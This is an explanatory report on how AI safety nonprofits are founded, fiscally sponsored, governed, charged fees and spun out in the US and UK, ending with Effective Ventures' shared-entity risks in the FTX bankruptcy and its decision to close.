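# Fiscal sponsorship, incubation and spinouts among AI safety nonprofits

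## How charities are started, governed and funded

AI safety nonprofits do research, training and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many began as a few researchers with a plan, perhaps a donor, and no legal entity of their own. An existing charity put them on its payroll and received money on their behalf. A charity that receives and controls money for a project without its own charitable status is called a fiscal sponsor, and the team is called a sponsored project. Other groups came out of an incubator, an organization that helps create new ones by providing some of what they need, such as an idea, founders, seed money, training and administration. A host is any organization inside which a project operates before it becomes independent, whether a fiscal sponsor, a parent charity or a university. A spinout is the project's move from its host into its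 own legal entity.

People go to this trouble because charitable status is worth a good deal and takes a while to get.

### Charitable status in the US and the UK

In the United States, founders usually seek tax exemption from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. Under the IRS's *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations*, the organization must exist and operate exclusively for exempt purposes, such as scientific or educational work, and none of its earnings may go to private shareholders or individuals. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work, which restricts AI policy groups more than research groups. The organization may not campaign for or against political candidates at all. It is exempt from federal income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts.

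Every 501(c)(3) organization is either a public charity or a private foundation. According to the IRS, a public charity generally has a broad base of support, while a private foundation relies on a small number of large donors. Most foundations mainly make grants and run few programs themselves. A charity that relies on public support has to show that support on its annual return, and the IRS's *EO operational requirements* sets the usual measuring period at five years, including the current one. Nolo's *IRS Charity Classification*, a legal publisher's guide, says that a new organization that can show it reasonably expects public support keeps public charity status for its first five years, regardless of the support it actually receives. A young group with one big donor can therefore operate as a public charity for some time before it has to meet the public support test.

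The counterpart in England and Wales is a registered charity, regulated by the Charity Commission. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators. The Charity Commission's *How to set up a charity (CC21a)* requires all of a charity's purposes to be charitable in law and to benefit the public or a sufficient section of it, so an organization with some non-charitable purposes doesn't qualify. Charities get tax relief and can reclaim tax on donations. A charity may work with other organizations, but it must be independent and make its own decisions about how to carry out its purposes. A founding body that wants a continuing say in a UK charity must respect that independence.

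### Why many grantmakers pay only charities

According to the IRS summary of the rule, a US private foundation that makes a grant to an AI safety organization owes an excise tax on it unless the recipient is a public charity or the foundation takes "expenditure responsibility" for the grant.

The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* lists what expenditure responsibility requires. Before paying, the foundation looks into the grantee's history and managers. An officer of the grantee then signs a commitment to repay anything not spent on the grant's purpose, keep records open to the foundation, report every year and spend none of the money on lobbying or elections. The foundation collects those reports and reports the grant to the IRS itself. Failing any one of the basic conditions makes the whole grant taxable. The Tax Court applied that standard to one foundation, the Mannheimer Charitable Trust, over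 its gifts to two other foundations.

Foundations can legally fund organizations that are not charities, but they must then do more of the supervision themselves. For a small foundation that makes many modest grants, it is easier to fund only charities.

Grants to individuals come under separate rules, but foundation money can reach an individual researcher through a public charity. The IRS's *Certain private foundation grants to public charities not treated as grants* allows this if the charity undertakes and controls the project and also controls the choice of the person paid. Much of fiscal sponsorship depends on this control, and a sponsor that merely forwarded the money would not meet these conditions.

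Some British funders insist on a registered charity number before they pay. The Charity Commission does not normally register a charity below its income threshold, but its *How to register a charity (CC21b)* allows an exception for one that can prove a funder has offered it significant money on condition that it registers.

### What founding a charity takes

The fees to apply for tax-exempt status are small. The IRS page *How much is the user fee for an exemption application?* lists $600 for Form 1023, the full application, and $275 for Form 1023-EZ, a shorter version for small organizations.

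Getting tax-exempt status can take more than six months. In early 2026 the IRS was issuing 80% of its Form 1023 decisions within 191 days, and it had not yet assigned a reviewer to applications that arrived after September 8, 2025. For the short form, it issued 80% of decisions within 22 days, or within 120 days if the application needed further review. But only organizations that expect to receive no more than about $50,000 a year can use the short form, which rules out nearly any team with salaries to pay. Founders who file the full form can ask for faster review. The IRS's *Applying for exemption* lists a pending grant as one accepted reason, if losing it would hurt the organization's ability to keep operating.

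In England and Wales a charity must register once its income passes £5,000 a year, or at any income if it is a charitable incorporated organisation (CIO), a legal form designed for charities. Before applying, the founders must settle the charity's purpose, legal structure, governing document, name, trustees and funding plan. The Charity Commission recommends at least three trustees with no connection to one another. It says it may take up to 45 working days to ask for more information. Its listed reasons for asking include generic text from AI tools and purposes that are "new or unusual", as an AI safety group's may well be.

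Many applications to register as a charity fail. The Charity Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) reports 11,759 applications and 4,650 new registrations in the year, equivalent to about 40%. Its *Charities face increasingly complex attacks, warns regulator* puts the approval rate at 45%, down from 72% in 2016–17. The 40% and 45% figures may differ because of timing. Some applications are fraudulent and presumably many are careless, so these rates probably overstate the risk of rejection for a well-advised research group. Still, registration is not a formality, and a registered charity then has payroll, accounts and annual returns to handle every year.

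### What a board does and who appoints it

A charity's board is the group of people legally responsible for it. Americans usually call them directors and the British call them trustees. Staff do the daily work, while the board sets the direction, approves the budget, hires and dismisses the chief executive, and checks that money is spent properly. Under the Charity Commission's guidance *The essential trustee*, trustees can delegate decisions to staff but never their overall responsibility.

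Many boards do less than this. In a 2007 Urban Institute study of more than 5,000 American nonprofits, only 32% of boards were very active in monitoring the organization's performance, according to *Members as Monitors*, a survey of state nonprofit law in the *Columbia Law Review*.

A charity's governing document, the legal text that creates it and sets its rules, determines who chooses the board. In most American charities, the sitting directors choose their successors, and nobody outside the board can vote them out. State officials can take directors to court, but their offices have few staff. A 2016 survey cited in *Members as Monitors* found that 31% of US states and territories had at most one full-time employee enforcing charity law.

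The main alternative is to give the charity a member in the legal sense. The District of Columbia's statute, as published by the D.C. Law Library, defines a member as a person with the right to select or vote for directors, or to vote on fundamental transactions. A charity may have thousands of members or only one, and that one may be another organization. American hospital groups often work this way. Brakman Reiser's *Decision-Makers Without Duties* describes how a parent nonprofit becomes the sole member of a subsidiary, gains the power to elect its board, and generally reserves further powers that directors would otherwise hold. Yet members, like typical shareholders, owe the corporation no fiduciary duties (the legal obligations of someone who manages property for others), so the parent can have more power over the subsidiary than any of its directors while owing it fewer obligations.

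UK law offers a similar choice. The Charity Commission's *Charity types* describes one model of CIO run solely by its trustees and another in which a wider membership votes on matters such as electing the trustees. A charity's governing document can also let an outside organization appoint some of its trustees. A retained seat is a place on the new organization's board that a host or incubator fills or has the right to fill.

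However they were chosen, board members in both countries owe the charity a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Care means doing the job with reasonable attention and skill, such as by reading the accounts, attending meetings and taking advice when a decision is beyond the board's competence. Under the UK's Trustee Act 2000, a trustee who has, or claims to have, special knowledge must meet a higher standard. Loyalty means acting solely in the charity's interests. The Charity Commission applies this to trustees appointed by another body, who may not act as that body's representatives. Sometimes the loyal decision is to merge the charity, or to spend all its money and close, because the duty does not require board members to keep the institution going.

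A conflict of interest arises when a decision-maker's other duty or interest could sway a decision made for the organization. British guidance distinguishes personal gain from a "conflict of loyalty", in which the trustee gains nothing but also serves, say, another charity that deals with this one. In ordinary speech, "conflict of interest" covers both. A director who works for the host and votes on what the project pays the host has an obvious conflict. The usual remedy is recusal, which means staying out of the discussion and the vote.

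### Restricted funds, mission drift and the company form

Donors often give money to a charity for a named purpose. The charity holds this money as a restricted fund, which it may spend only on that purpose. Under the UK accounting standard quoted in *Restricted funds* (Lockey, 2024), the restriction can come from the donor's own declaration or from the wording of a fundraising appeal, and one charity may hold several restricted funds at once. If a donor gives £100,000 for research on detecting deception in AI models, the charity cannot use it to cover a shortfall in its conference budget. In the UK, trustees who spend charity funds on the wrong purposes may have to repay them personally.

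Mission drift is a lasting shift of an organization's work away from its founding purpose. Charity law limits it somewhat. British charities usually cannot change their legal purposes completely, and most need the Charity Commission's permission to change them at all. But those purposes can be very broad, so a charity founded "to advance scientific research into artificial intelligence" could move from safety testing to making models more capable without changing its governing document. The regulator would probably have no breach to act on, even though the founders might consider the move a betrayal.

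Some AI safety teams become companies instead. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Unlike a charity, it can sell shares to investors, but it cannot offer donors a charitable deduction. A private foundation that funds a PBC must exercise expenditure responsibility. The name causes confusion in California, where the nonprofit code uses "public benefit corporation" for charities.

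### Three ways to start

In a hypothetical case, three researchers in the US want to study how language models conceal information, and a private foundation is ready to give them $400,000 as their first grant.

If they start independently, they incorporate, write bylaws, recruit a board and file Form 1023. At the early-2026 pace, they should expect a decision to take half a year or more. The foundation can hold the money until then, or exercise expenditure responsibility and pay sooner. The three choose the organization's first board and are responsible for all of its paperwork.

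If they start inside a host, they sign an agreement with a fiscal sponsor. The foundation pays the sponsor, which holds the grant as a restricted fund for the project and puts the three on its payroll. They can begin as soon as the agreement and the money are in place. In exchange, the sponsor takes a fee, and its board, which need not include any of them, makes the final decisions on their spending. The Charity Commission suggests working with an existing charity as an alternative to founding a new one.

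With an incubator, the three may not know each other yet. Two of them join a program with a rough idea, meet the third there, and get training, some seed money and an introduction to the foundation. The incubator may want a seat on the board afterwards. The program does not automatically give them legal status, so they still have to form a charity or a company, or find a sponsor, before the foundation's grant can arrive. The routes therefore overlap a good deal, and a single organization can pass through an incubator, then a sponsor, then a spinout.

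The range of hosts has widened over fifteen years. The Centre for Effective Altruism started in Oxford in 2011 as an umbrella charity for projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The umbrella charity later took the name Effective Ventures. From about 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities and specialist sponsors such as Ashgro also hosted outside teams. By March 2026, *Founder Toolkit*, an online directory for people starting AI safety organizations, listed seven fiscal sponsors, eight incubators and ten venture investors, a few of which also make grants. The sponsors ranged from Players Philanthropy Fund, a generalist with over 600 projects, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which mostly supports university research groups.

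## What a fiscal sponsor controls and what it charges

A fiscal sponsor always has the final say over the money it holds for a project, and often over the project's staff. Its degree of control depends on the legal form of the arrangement. American practitioners refer to these forms by letter, following *Fiscal Sponsorship: Six Ways to Do It Right*, a 1993 book by the attorney Gregory Colvin.

In Model A the project is part of the sponsor and has no separate legal existence. According to *The Models*, a summary taken from the book's third edition, the sponsor therefore pays the project's bills, takes on its liabilities and generally treats its paid staff as employees. In Model C the project stays outside the sponsor, which raises money for the project's purposes and grants it to the project. In Model L, a newer form, the project is a limited liability company (LLC) owned solely by the sponsor.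 The LLC can accept deductible donations in its own name, and its separate legal existence helps protect the sponsor if someone sues the project. For IRS reporting, though, the LLC counts as part of the sponsor.

Some people also use "fiscal sponsorship" for a bookkeeping and payroll service sold to a charity that has its own tax exemption (Colvin's Model F). The charity makes the decisions and the provider carries them out, so most of what follows doesn't apply.

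### What the contract settles

A Model A project does not legally exist, so its founders sign the agreement themselves, and they usually then join the sponsor's staff. The *FAQs* of Ashgro, a sponsor that specializes in AI safety, describe the project lead becoming an Ashgro employee. A lead who later disagrees with the sponsor about the contract is therefore disagreeing with their employer. In Model C, the outside team signs as a grantee. The *Model C Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Template* from Social Impact Commons, a nonprofit that advises sponsors, is meant mainly for single initiatives. If a team runs several projects in a row, the sponsor can require a new agreement for each.

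**Receiving the grant.** In Models A and C, the funder pays the sponsor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants in AI safety and related fields to large donors, lists the charity that receives the money in a separate column of its grant table. In the 2026 round, Ashgro receives the money for AI Safety Camp, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) receives the money for the Oxford China Policy Lab. A project's public name may not identify its sponsor. Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, used to operate as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA Training for Good" (DBA means "doing business as").

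**Employing staff.** A Model A sponsor is the legal employer. It runs payroll, sets employment policies and can dismiss people, including the founder. A Model C team hires its own staff and carries the legal risk of doing so. An LLC can employ staff itself, but its owner can still replace its managers.

**Owning research and data.** Whoever employs the staff usually owns what they produce. Under the Model A terms of Superbloom (2026), a design nonprofit that sponsors projects, the sponsor owns any intellectual property the project creates unless the two agree otherwise in writing. For an AI safety team, that could cover code, datasets and unpublished results. This may not matter much to a team that publishes everything, but a team with a private set of test questions for AI models should settle ownership before it signs, because the questions lose their value if they leak. In Model C, the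 team normally owns what it makes, subject to the terms of the grant.

**Reporting to the tax authority.** US charities file an annual return called Form 990. The sponsor's return covers both Model A projects and Model L companies. A Model C sponsor reports the grants it makes, and the recipient handles its own taxes. Outsiders can learn little about sponsorship from these returns because Form 990 has never required organizations to identify themselves as fiscal sponsors.

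That may change, because the IRS plans to revise Form 990 to get clearer reporting on sponsorship, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding* (April 2026). The Treasury is worried that some organizations use sponsors to obscure where their money comes from and how they use it, according to Covington's *Treasury Announces IRS Plans to Revise Form 990* (2026). The announcement did not specify any new questions (EY, *Treasury announces pending Form 990 revisions amid push for greater transparency*, 2026), so it is hard to say how much an ordinary research sponsor would have to disclose.

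**Ending the contract.** Project leaders usually reserve the right to leave, but in Model A the money and other assets belong to the sponsor, so that right doesn't settle what they can take with them. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships*, a 2025 legal clinic guide, recommends agreeing early on a timeline and the transfer of assets, since leaving can be complicated. A project can also move to another sponsor. The receiving charity for the Agent Foundations Field Network, a technical research group, was Ashgro in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round and the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk in 2026.

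### Why the sponsor must have the last word

Under US tax law, Model A and Model C sponsorships can't be treated as service contracts in which the team pays a fee and the sponsor does the paperwork.

The IRS ruled in 1968 that a 501(c)(3) charity could give money to organizations without tax exemption and keep its own exemption if it limited the grants to projects serving its own exempt purposes, retained control and discretion over the money, and kept records showing that the money went to those purposes (Revenue Ruling 68-489). In *National Foundation v. United States* (1987), the US Claims Court sided with a charity that had been refused an exemption by the IRS and that raised money for projects its donors had proposed. The court did so in large part because the charity had full control of the donated funds and could turn projects down.

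A sponsor that gives up this control becomes what tax lawyers call a conduit. Its donors can lose their deductions, and a foundation may find that its grant did not go to a public charity. Adler & Colvin, a law firm that advises nonprofits, describes a 2011 IRS ruling on a "friends of" charity formed to support one foreign school. The charity had promised in its application to investigate grantees and make sure they spent the money properly, but it kept no record of doing either. Its board never met, and outsiders could sign checks on its accounts. The IRS found that it did not qualify for exemption. The lawyers call the case "extremely egregious", and a sponsor that approves budgets and reads reports does far more than this charity did. They also warn about more everyday informality, such as a donor writing the check to the project because that is the name the donor knows.

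Donors typically give because they trust a particular team, but the tax treatment of the gift depends on the sponsor having authority over that team's spending. A contract can say that the team will set its research agenda, choose its hires and publish under its own name. Sponsors have good reason to keep these promises, since one that meddled would soon struggle to attract projects. However, a contract that barred the sponsor from ever overruling the team on spending would undermine the control that makes the donation deductible. Projects' autonomy is therefore mostly a custom, and the sponsor's board can suspend it.

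The rules on restricted funds require a sponsor to spend a gift on its stated purpose, but they don't give the people who raised the money a right to run the work. This protects a project less than its founders might assume. Many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, for example, are worded as "general support of" a named project. A sponsor could dismiss the project's director, appoint another and keep spending the grant on the same project, though that would be a drastic step and the next funder would presumably notice.

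Some hosts give a project its own governing group. Rethink Priorities advertised for the founder of a new project whose "provisional governing body" would be an Advisory Committee. Its members were to act as fiduciaries and advise on strategy. This arrangement lets the founder consult people who know the project well and get some practice working with a board. The host's board still has legal authority over the committee.

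### How sponsors behave in practice

The best data on American fiscal sponsors comes from *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023). The 100 sponsors that answered its survey supported 12,184 projects and held about $2.6 billion in project funding. Three-quarters did not involve project representatives in governance, and most of the others gave them only an advisory role. Only 35% let projects view their own financial records directly. Roughly one in four did not send projects reports comparing actual spending with the budget, which makes it harder for a team leader to tell whether there is money for another hire.

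Over the reporting year, 86% of the sponsors turned away a total of 897 projects, about one for every two they accepted.

The survey's headline totals call for some caution. The researchers emailed 696 organizations and 14% responded. They give a margin of error of nine percentage points, but that assumes the sponsors that answered resemble those that didn't, and a long voluntary survey probably attracts the better-organized ones. One respondent accounts for 4,952 of the projects, or 41%, while the median sponsor had 29. Only 59 sponsors supplied the revenue figures behind the $2.6 billion, and the 16 largest organizations account for about 85% of reported project spending. Social Impact Commons, which produced the survey, also advises sponsors and argues for more funding for them. Nobody knows how many sponsors exist in the US, and Petkeviciute and colleagues guess between 500 and 5,000.

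The most common fields in the sample were community development, the arts and the environment. The survey is a rough guide to what an AI safety team should expect, but there is no comparable survey of AI safety sponsors.

### What the fee buys

Most sponsors charge a percentage of the project's income. Petkeviciute and colleagues found fixed rates between 5% and 12%. Sponsors offering only Model C charged 6–8%, while those offering only Model A charged 8–12%. The higher Model A rates make sense because a Model A sponsor also takes on employees and liability. Northeastern University School of Law gives wider ranges of 4–9% for Model C and 10–15% for Model A.

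If a foundation awards $1 million for a Model A project and the sponsor charges 8% of income, the sponsor takes $80,000 and the remaining $920,000 goes into a restricted fund for the project. The fee doesn't cover salaries, payroll taxes, benefits, travel or computing, which all come out of the $920,000. If the sponsor instead charges 8% of spending, the project can spend $1,000,000 ÷ 1.08, or about $925,900, and the fee is about $74,100. The difference is small, but with a fee on spending the sponsor earns its money as the work happens, so a project that closes early pays less.

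What would the team pay to do its own administration? Costs vary a lot, so the following figures are only illustrative:

- a half-time operations manager, $50,000
- bookkeeping and a payroll service, $15,000
- the annual tax return and an audit, $15,000
- insurance, $5,000

That comes to $85,000 a year, before any legal fees for setting up the charity. If the $1 million covers one year, the two routes cost about the same, but the sponsor is ready now. If the grant has to last two years, the sponsor still takes $80,000, while the team's own administration would cost $170,000.

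The comparison depends on the project's size. A project with $300,000 a year pays $24,000 at the same rate, which would hardly cover a good part-time operations manager. One with $3 million a year pays $240,000, which would more than cover two full-time operations staff. A percentage fee is therefore good value for small projects but becomes worse value as they grow, unless the sponsor lowers its rate for larger ones. This gives growing teams a financial reason to leave, besides any wish for independence.

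Low fees can also be a problem if they don't cover the sponsor's costs. Around half of sponsors with annual expenses under $10 million told Petkeviciute and colleagues that they did not recover the full cost of sponsorship. Those sponsors must either be subsidized or economize on the staff who check invoices and watch the accounts.

### The AI safety sponsors and their terms

AI safety teams' sponsors differ a good deal in what they offer. Ashgro is for small or temporary projects, such as a single researcher with a grant or a new five-person policy group. Its rate depends on the project's size, headcount and complexity, and project leads can check their remaining funds through an online portal. Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit, runs its own programs and sponsors a few outside teams on terms described in its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. It handles the money, contracts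 and filings, while each team does its own recruiting and fundraising. It promises applicants a decision within two weeks of a first call.

Rethink Priorities is the expensive option. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists a typical starting fee of 14%, for a service that goes well beyond accounting. The five-person team can employ people through a legal entity in the US or UK, or through a contracted employer elsewhere. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, which had spent $19.7 million in direct costs. It had also completed 16 hiring rounds for projects, brought in 114 staff and obtained 32 visas for the US and UK. In a testimonial the sponsor chose for its website, the director of Epoch, a research group that has since left, credits the team with freeing up hundreds of hours of staff time. A founder who has to hire six people quickly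 might well find the higher fee worthwhile.

Players Philanthropy Fund has no particular connection to AI. According to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund*, it offers both Model A and Model C to charities of nearly every kind, including youth programs, disaster relief and documentary film. Each project can view its dedicated bank account at any time but cannot make payments from it directly. A generalist sponsor like this may know little about AI research, but it may also have fewer opinions about how a project should do it.

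SparkWell, a program of the charity Anti Entropy, hosts projects for 6, 12 or 24 months while they test their ideas, get mentoring and prepare to become independent organizations. The deadline is useful for teams that might otherwise stay with a sponsor out of inertia, but it could be uncomfortable for a team whose funding is late.

BERI, by contrast, does not charge the groups it helps, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 to support university research groups working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Donors pay for the services, and by July 2022 they included the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, who had given more than $7 million, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had given more than $3.3 million. BERI also receives grants for projects outside this original model, including the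 Oxford China Policy Lab.

| Sponsor | Published fee | Fee on a $1 million grant | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10% of project income | $50,000–$100,000 | AI safety focus |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | About $65,000 | At least $100,000 in spending a year |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% of deposits | $60,000 | Budget of at least $30,000 a year |
| SparkWell | 7% of funds raised | $70,000 | Stay of 6 to 24 months |
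| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | $140,000 or more | Varies with the project's needs |
| BERI | Free to university groups | None for those groups | Work on existential risk |

The cheapest sponsor in the table is not necessarily the best value, because a team that pays 6% and then hires a recruiter, a visa lawyer and an events contractor could easily spend more than one that pays 14%. The sponsor's own stability also matters, since a Model A project's money sits in the same legal entity as the money of the sponsor's other projects.

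### How funders see sponsored projects

A team may also lose some grants by having a sponsor. For *Considering Barriers to Funding Fiscal Sponsorship*, Zettas, Ely and Andersson (2026) interviewed 68 leaders of American sponsors and sponsored projects. The leaders reported that funders often regard sponsored projects as less legitimate, misunderstand what the sponsor does, and resist paying the sponsor's costs when a budget calls them a "fee". All of a sponsor's Model A projects also share one employer identification number, the tax number that many funders use to tell applicants apart. If a foundation accepts only one application per number, those projects would have to compete for a single slot. A sponsor in another state can also make a local project look ineligible for local money.

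These are the views of people seeking grants, and the study did not interview the funders. Some funders who seem to applicants to misunderstand sponsorship may deliberately prefer organizations with their own boards. AI safety projects probably have an easier time, at least with the field's specialist funders. Six entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round name Ashgro as the receiving charity, and six more name BERI on behalf of another group. The fund routinely lists the project and the charity in separate columns, so it clearly understands the arrangement. A team seeking money from a community foundation or a government agency will probably have to explain more.

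### Intellectual independence at IAPS

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank focused on US policy, grew out of Rethink Priorities' AI governance team and later described itself as a sponsored project. In spring 2026, IAPS's *Governance* called intellectual independence one of the institute's core values. It also stated that IAPS was "accountable to Rethink Priorities' Board of Directors" and that the sponsor's operations department met the institute's operational needs.

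The two statements are compatible because IAPS defines independence by where its money comes from. It accepts no money from for-profit organizations and none that it believes might compromise its work. This rule is valuable for a group that writes about AI regulation, since AI companies have an interest in its conclusions. But the rule doesn't apply to the sponsor's control. Rethink Priorities' board had final authority over the project, so it could in principle have ended a line of research or stopped a publication it thought too risky for the parent organization. Neither organization's public account of the relationship suggests that it did.

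A sponsored project can be "independent" in the sense that funders don't dictate its findings and its researchers run their own work from day to day, but the sponsor still has authority over it. A sponsor could strengthen the claim to independence by agreeing in writing to review the project's publications only for legal problems. Such an agreement is probably compatible with the tax rule, which concerns control over money and its charitable use, and it would give readers firmer assurance than a statement of values.

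IAPS has been separating from its sponsor, Rethink Priorities. In its plans for 2026, Rethink Priorities wrote that an "upcoming spin-out" had placed extra demands on its operations staff. When asked why IAPS was leaving, it said both organizations thought they could have more impact apart, partly because they needed different operational support. It did not mention any dispute over research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity for IAPS in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 it named a new corporation, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Inc. IAPS's website (2026) still carried a notice of Rethink Priorities' sponsorship alongside a post from mid-May. The new corporation can evidently receive its own grants, but the notice suggests that in the spring either the handover was unfinished or the website was out of date.

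## What happens when many projects share one legal entity

A sponsored project takes on the risks of its sponsor's other projects. A Model A sponsor owns all the money its projects raise (Nonprofit Brief, *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?*, 2026), and it owes all their debts. Someone injured at one project's conference sues the sponsor. If a donor's money turns out to be stolen, the people trying to recover it go to the sponsor, whichever project spent it. When a project overspends, the sponsor still owes that project's staff their wages and may have to pay them from a bank account that also holds other projects' grants.

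Holding each grant as a restricted fund doesn't physically stop anyone from spending the money on something else, and a project's recorded balance can remain positive after the cash is gone.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose a host has 12 projects, and each has a 2% chance per year of causing an event that affects the whole charity, such as a large lawsuit or a regulator's investigation. If the events are independent, the host's chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 21.5%, in a single year and about 70% over five years. A project on its own would face a 2% chance in a single year and a little under 10% over five years.

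The 2% figure is only an illustration. At 0.5% per project, the host's annual risk would be about 6%. When the individual risks are small, the host's risk is roughly the risk per project multiplied by the number of projects, so each new project slightly raises the risk to all the others.

This arithmetic includes only the number of events, not their size. A $200,000 legal bill could close a small standalone project, while a host with $20 million might pay it and keep operating. Sharing an entity therefore works like insurance against small losses, if the host has its own money to cover them. But a large enough loss can close projects that had nothing to do with it.

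The weakest assumption is that the projects' risks are independent. Projects under one host often have the same donors, so they tend to get into trouble in the same years. If all 12 always did, the host's annual risk would fall back to 2%. If half of each project's risk came from a common cause, it would be about 12%. Shared causes therefore lower the host's risk, but they also reduce what the projects would gain by separating. For example, fraud by a donor who had funded all 12 would hurt them even if they were separate charities.

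### Effective Ventures before the crisis

Effective Ventures (EV) is the main example in AI safety. It began in 2011 with two projects: Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. By November 2022 it housed eleven named projects and three independent researchers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, shared the organization with two grantmakers, a magazine, a fellowship for teenagers and Wytham Abbey, a historic house near Oxford that EV had bought for workshops. One project was called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had also been EV's own name, and this caused widespread confusion.

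Legally there were two charities, EV UK and EV US, and EV UK was the sole member of EV US until December 2022. With both charities, projects could hire staff and receive tax-deductible donations in either country.

Income grew much faster than the staff available to manage it. Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* lists income of £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 and £140.6 million in the following year, when the accounts covered both charities. The number of employees rose from 29 to 49.

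Neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer board members made the executive decisions. They gave EV more time than most nonprofit directors give, but had to divide it among a dozen projects. In mid-2022 EV had one in-house lawyer, who had started that July and covered every project operating in the UK. EV US had no full-time counterpart. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that EV UK had no dedicated finance team until 2022, and that it did not follow its financial policies or review them regularly as its income grew. EV also had no policy for what would happen if one project endangered the others or ran out of money.

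### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, funded effective altruism on a large scale through the FTX Foundation. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The bankruptcy exposed an overspending problem that EV had created. During 2022, some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so in effect they were spending unrestricted money that EV had not committed to any of them.

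Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) lists four project funds in deficit in June 2023. The largest deficit, £1.4 million, belonged to the Atlas Fellowship, a program for high-school students, which had already left EV. EV UK used £1.54 million from its common pool of unrestricted funds to cover that deficit and one other. Its free reserves, the money it could spend on anything, fell from £11.8 million to £1.6 million over the year. Part of that fall occurred because the charity stopped counting money for CEA and EA Funds, a grantmaking project, as free.

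FTX's bankruptcy estate, which was collecting money for creditors, could also claim back what FTX had already given. In December 2023 EV announced that the two charities would pay the estate a total of $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV UK's share was $4.2 million. EV said all of this money came either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use. The settlement therefore didn't use up grants that other donors had given for other work, but the rest of the projects suffered in less direct ways.

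Investigations were one cost. EV hired the law firm Mintz to examine its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. The legal fees for this and related work came to more than $750,000, not counting staff time. EV never published the details, partly to preserve legal privilege, so outsiders have only a summary.

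The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into EV UK in December 2022, a month after the charity reported FTX's bankruptcy to it. At that point EV UK held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX or its affiliates. The trustees set this money aside and obtained a legal defense from the National Crime Agency against money-laundering charges.

After a 17-month inquiry, the Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity's funds and had complied with their legal duties in doing so. It found weak financial controls and too little training and disclosure on conflicts of interest. Two trustees also held FTX Foundation roles, but the Commission found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over FTX money. A second report from the charity, about a past safeguarding incident involving a trustee, also came up during the inquiry. The Commission gave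 the trustees formal advice and took no stronger action against them.

The regulator's conclusions were fairly favorable, but until they came, every project still in the UK charity was part of an organization under investigation.

### One communications policy for everyone

The clearest example of shared risk at EV was a rule in November and December 2022 that required staff and board members to get central approval for any public communication related to FTX. EV's lawyers had repeatedly warned that public statements carried serious legal risk, and a lawsuit over one person's remark would have cost all the projects money.

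The projects differed greatly in how much they wanted to speak about FTX. Some had public audiences who expected an explanation, and others had nothing to gain from discussing it. If they had been separate organizations, each could have weighed the risk for itself. William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement and then an EV UK trustee, tried several times to publish something about FTX, but EV's lawyers strongly advised against allowing it.

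EV loosened the policy in stages. By February 2023, staff needed approval only to comment on EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX, but some remained confused or frightened and kept quiet. Zachary Robinson, who became interim chief executive of EV US in January 2023, later judged that the policy had contributed to a loss of trust in the movement's leaders and institutions. But he was very unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake, since it may have prevented lawsuits.

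### The case for closing Effective Ventures

In 2023, EV appointed two chief executives, hired lawyers and experienced finance staff, tightened its spending controls and wrote new conflict-of-interest rules. That November, the UK trustees decided to move every project into an independent entity and sponsor no new ones.

Robinson's first reason for closing was that most of the projects wanted to leave. Separate entities would also stop one project's legal, financial or reputational trouble from spreading to the rest. A charity with a lot of money is an attractive target for lawsuits, and more people may have a reason to sue if it does many kinds of work. He thought GovAI and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had very little to gain from sharing a legal entity. Any policy that covered both a public campaign and a quiet research team was bound to be a compromise. Finally,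 independent projects would have boards that could concentrate on them.

These are good reasons, though Robinson had a stake in the matter. By the time he set them out in full, he was also chief executive of CEA, one of the projects due to leave.

A year earlier, Ludwig (2022), in *Bad Omens in current EA Governance*, had called for a breakup, at first because he thought the structure was meant to give EV's board central control over strategy. After others corrected him, he accepted that its purpose was to share administration and oversight, but he still thought the projects had too little protection from legal risk. A staff member of Giving What We Can replied that many versions of a split would set that project back by one or two years, because it would need to set up new charities in two countries, cancel and restart every recurring donation, and might lose some bequests. Another commenter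 guessed that sharing an entity saved only the low tens of thousands of dollars in fixed costs, which is trivial for an organization with a budget of several million. Both may be right, since the delay would come mostly from the move itself and the commenter was estimating running costs.

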